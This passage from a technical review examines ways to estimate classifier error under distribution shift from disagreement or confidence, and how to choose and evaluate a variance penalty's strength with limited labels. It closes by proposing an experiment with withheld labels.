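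Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. That bound does not always hold in their own results, where the Laplace approximation gave about a hundred times the reference variance. A method that trains variance upwards could also exceed the true uncertainty.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement or confidence

Some methods for classifiers estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images and counted how often the two predicted different classes for unlabelled test images. If each network has an error rate of ε, this disagreement rate can be between 0 and 2ε, but in practice it was close to ε. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different initial weights, the average error was 33.7%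 and the disagreement rate was 30.7%.

The rate at which two training runs disagree provably equals the error rate of a single run, on average, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. With two classes, A and B, take all the inputs for which a share q of the runs would predict A. Two random runs disagree on these inputs with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of these inputs really belong to A, so a single run is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.8, both rates are 32%. But if only 60% of these inputs belong to A, the disagreement rate stays at 32% while the error rate is 44%.

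Garg and colleagues (2022) use confidence instead. Their method, as described in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022), sets a confidence threshold on labelled data from the familiar population so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. If the error rate is 10%, the least confident 10% of predictions fall below the threshold. If 25% of predictions on a new population fall below it, the estimated error rate there is 25%. This assumes that a given level of confidence indicates errors equally well in both populations. The method worked better with entropy than with the highest class probability, and better than disagreement, but its estimates also got worse as the shift grew.

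Disagreement has had some success at estimating error under shift. Jiang and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on one style of image and tested them on another. The styles were photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches, all showing the same seven kinds of object. Disagreement roughly matched the error in nine of the twelve combinations, but not when networks went from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, or from sketches to photographs. A user without labels would not know which combinations were the exceptions.

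Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular, because checking calibration on the new population requires the labels that the method is meant to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. To test whether calibration can be assumed, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. Calibration worsened on both datasets as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rate still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, apart from a constant offset. Disagreement may therefore be better for ranking populations by difficulty than for estimating the error on any one of them.

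Disagreement between two networks puts a lower bound on their combined error rate, even if neither is calibrated. If they disagree on 30% of the inputs, at least one of them is wrong on each of those inputs, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and one of the rates is at least 15%. Comparing a penalised network with an unpenalised one in this way can prove that a problem exists, but it cannot identify the worse network, and perfect agreement does not rule out errors that both networks share.

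### Training on the signal

Training networks to agree on unlabelled inputs removes the basis for estimating error from their disagreement. Suppose again that 80% of runs predict A for a group of inputs, and that training on agreement makes every run predict A. The disagreement rate, which serves as the estimated error rate, falls from 32% to zero. If 80% of the inputs belong to A, the actual error rate falls only from 32% to 20%. If the shift means that 80% belong to B, the actual error rate rises from 68% to 80%.

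Minimising entropy can also make an error estimate based on a confidence threshold too low. Once every prediction is above the threshold, the estimated error rate is zero, even if the network predicts the same class for every input. Training for uncertainty on outliers can make the estimate too high if it also lowers confidence on shifted images that the network still classifies correctly.

Test-time adaptation shows that entropy can become unreliable as a check when training minimises it, because entropy can keep falling after accuracy has started to drop. Press and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how images move between clusters, but such a measure can remain a useful check only while training does not optimise it too.

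### Choosing the penalty strength

Developers cannot determine λ from unlabelled inputs alone. In the linear example, a stronger penalty always lowers the variance, whatever happens to the error. Developers therefore need labels, and the options differ in what they assume about where those labels come from.

A small labelled validation set is the simplest option, but it needs enough examples, and they must represent the inputs the model will predict on. With 100 labels, Jean and colleagues used the same ten validation examples to choose λ and to decide when to stop training. The penalty reduced root-mean-square error by a median of 4.2%, or about 8% in squared error. If the errors of the models with and without the penalty are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.95, comparing the models on ten examples would identify the better one only about two times in three. It would take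 about 220 examples for the difference to reach two standard errors.

λ may not need to be chosen precisely. When predicting village wealth with 300 labels, Jean and colleagues' method beat deep kernel learning for values of λ from 0.1 to 10. Far fewer labels are enough to detect a serious failure. In the linear example, the posterior variance was the same whether the squared error was 0.02 or 15.25. With label noise of variance 1, the average squared gap between predictions and labels would be about 1 in the good case and 16 in the bad one, and 20 labels from the target population would easily distinguish them.

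Chan and colleagues describe the choice of settings as an open problem when the target population has no labels. They used propensity score matching to build a validation set from the American patients who most resembled the British ones. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a record belongs to the target population, given its recorded characteristics. The method assumes that similar patients face the same risk in both countries, that the recorded characteristics capture the relevant similarities, and that every kind of British patient has an American counterpart. British patients without a counterpart are not represented in the validation set, although their predictions most need checking. Holding out the matched records also removes the American patients most informative about Britain from training, unless the developers retrain on all the records after choosing λ.

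Importance weighting keeps an ordinary validation set but gives more weight to examples that are common in the target population. With p(x) for the density of the labelled inputs and p′(x) for that of the target inputs, the average loss ℓ on the target population is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell\right]$$

Under covariate shift, the formula is exact if the ratio is known and p(x) is positive wherever p′(x) is. In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio, and a few examples with large weights can dominate the average. In Chan and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the average squared weight is e⁴, or about 55, so the 50 labelled points carry roughly as much information as one labelled point from the target population.

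The same ratio, multiplied by m/n, is the variance that transductive dropout's penalty would produce if nothing else restricted it. Weighted validation is therefore least reliable at the inputs where the penalty raises the variance most, because labelled examples are rare there.

Neither matching nor weighting helps with semantic shift, since no labelled example belongs to an unknown class. Developers can test λ on known outliers instead, but only on kinds they have anticipated.

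### Scores on penalised inputs

Even a full set of target labels can give a misleading result if the evaluation uses the same inputs as the penalty. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 input variables, and a strong penalty shrinks its outputs at ten inputs. If the labels do little to counteract the penalty, the variance at those ten inputs falls almost to zero. But ten inputs span at most ten of the 1,000 directions in which the coefficients can vary. If new inputs vary equally in every direction and the coefficients were equally uncertain in each before the penalty, the average variance at new inputs falls by only about 1%.

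Scores on ordinary training inputs are too optimistic because the model has fitted their labels. Training uses no labels for the penalised inputs, so the prediction error on them may be higher or lower than on new inputs. The bias in the variance is more predictable because the penalty has pushed the variance in a known direction. Calibration can therefore differ between penalised and new inputs even when both come from the same population.

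In the transductive setting, the goal is to predict well on the penalised inputs themselves, so it is appropriate to score the model on them. Chan and colleagues appear to have used the same British patients in the penalty and in the evaluation, so their results describe those patients, not future ones. They suggest that retraining is worthwhile only when a significant amount of new data has shifted further than the original target data. That advice assumes the learned variance carries over to new patients from the same population, and checking this requires a separate test group. Jean and colleagues kept one by reserving 1,000 test examples and using only the remaining unlabelled examples in the penalty.

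### An experiment with withheld labels

The most useful experiment would take several labelled populations, such as hospitals or countries, and withhold the labels of all but one during training. Each withheld population would supply one group of inputs for the penalty and another for testing. Researchers would train models with penalties that lower the variance, raise it or hold the outputs near a reference, over a range of λ that includes zero. They would use the withheld labels to compare squared error, calibration and variance on both groups. Repeating the training on different samples of the labelled data, as Jiménez and colleagues did, would separate bias from variance.

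The value of the comparison lies in how the measurements change together as λ increases.

| Variance at new inputs | Squared error at new inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The penalty has improved the predictions |
| Falls | Stays the same | Only the stated confidence has changed |
| Falls | Rises | The penalty has added more bias than it removed variance |
| Rises, mostly where errors are large | Stays the same | The added uncertainty is informative |
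| Rises everywhere | Stays the same | The penalty has only widened the intervals |

Calibration would show whether the new variance matches the squared error. Suppose the penalty halves the variance and reduces the squared error by a tenth. The predictions have improved, but a model that was calibrated before is now overconfident.

The experiment could also test the rules for choosing λ. Researchers would have to record the value each rule selects before revealing the withheld labels, then compare the resulting error with that of the best λ in hindsight. They could also check whether estimates based on disagreement still follow the true error as the penalty becomes stronger.

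The number of populations matters more than the number of labels in each, because thousands of patients from one hospital still represent only one shift. If a penalty were equally likely to help or harm in each population, it would help in all of three independently chosen populations with probability 1/8, and in all of eight with probability 1/256.
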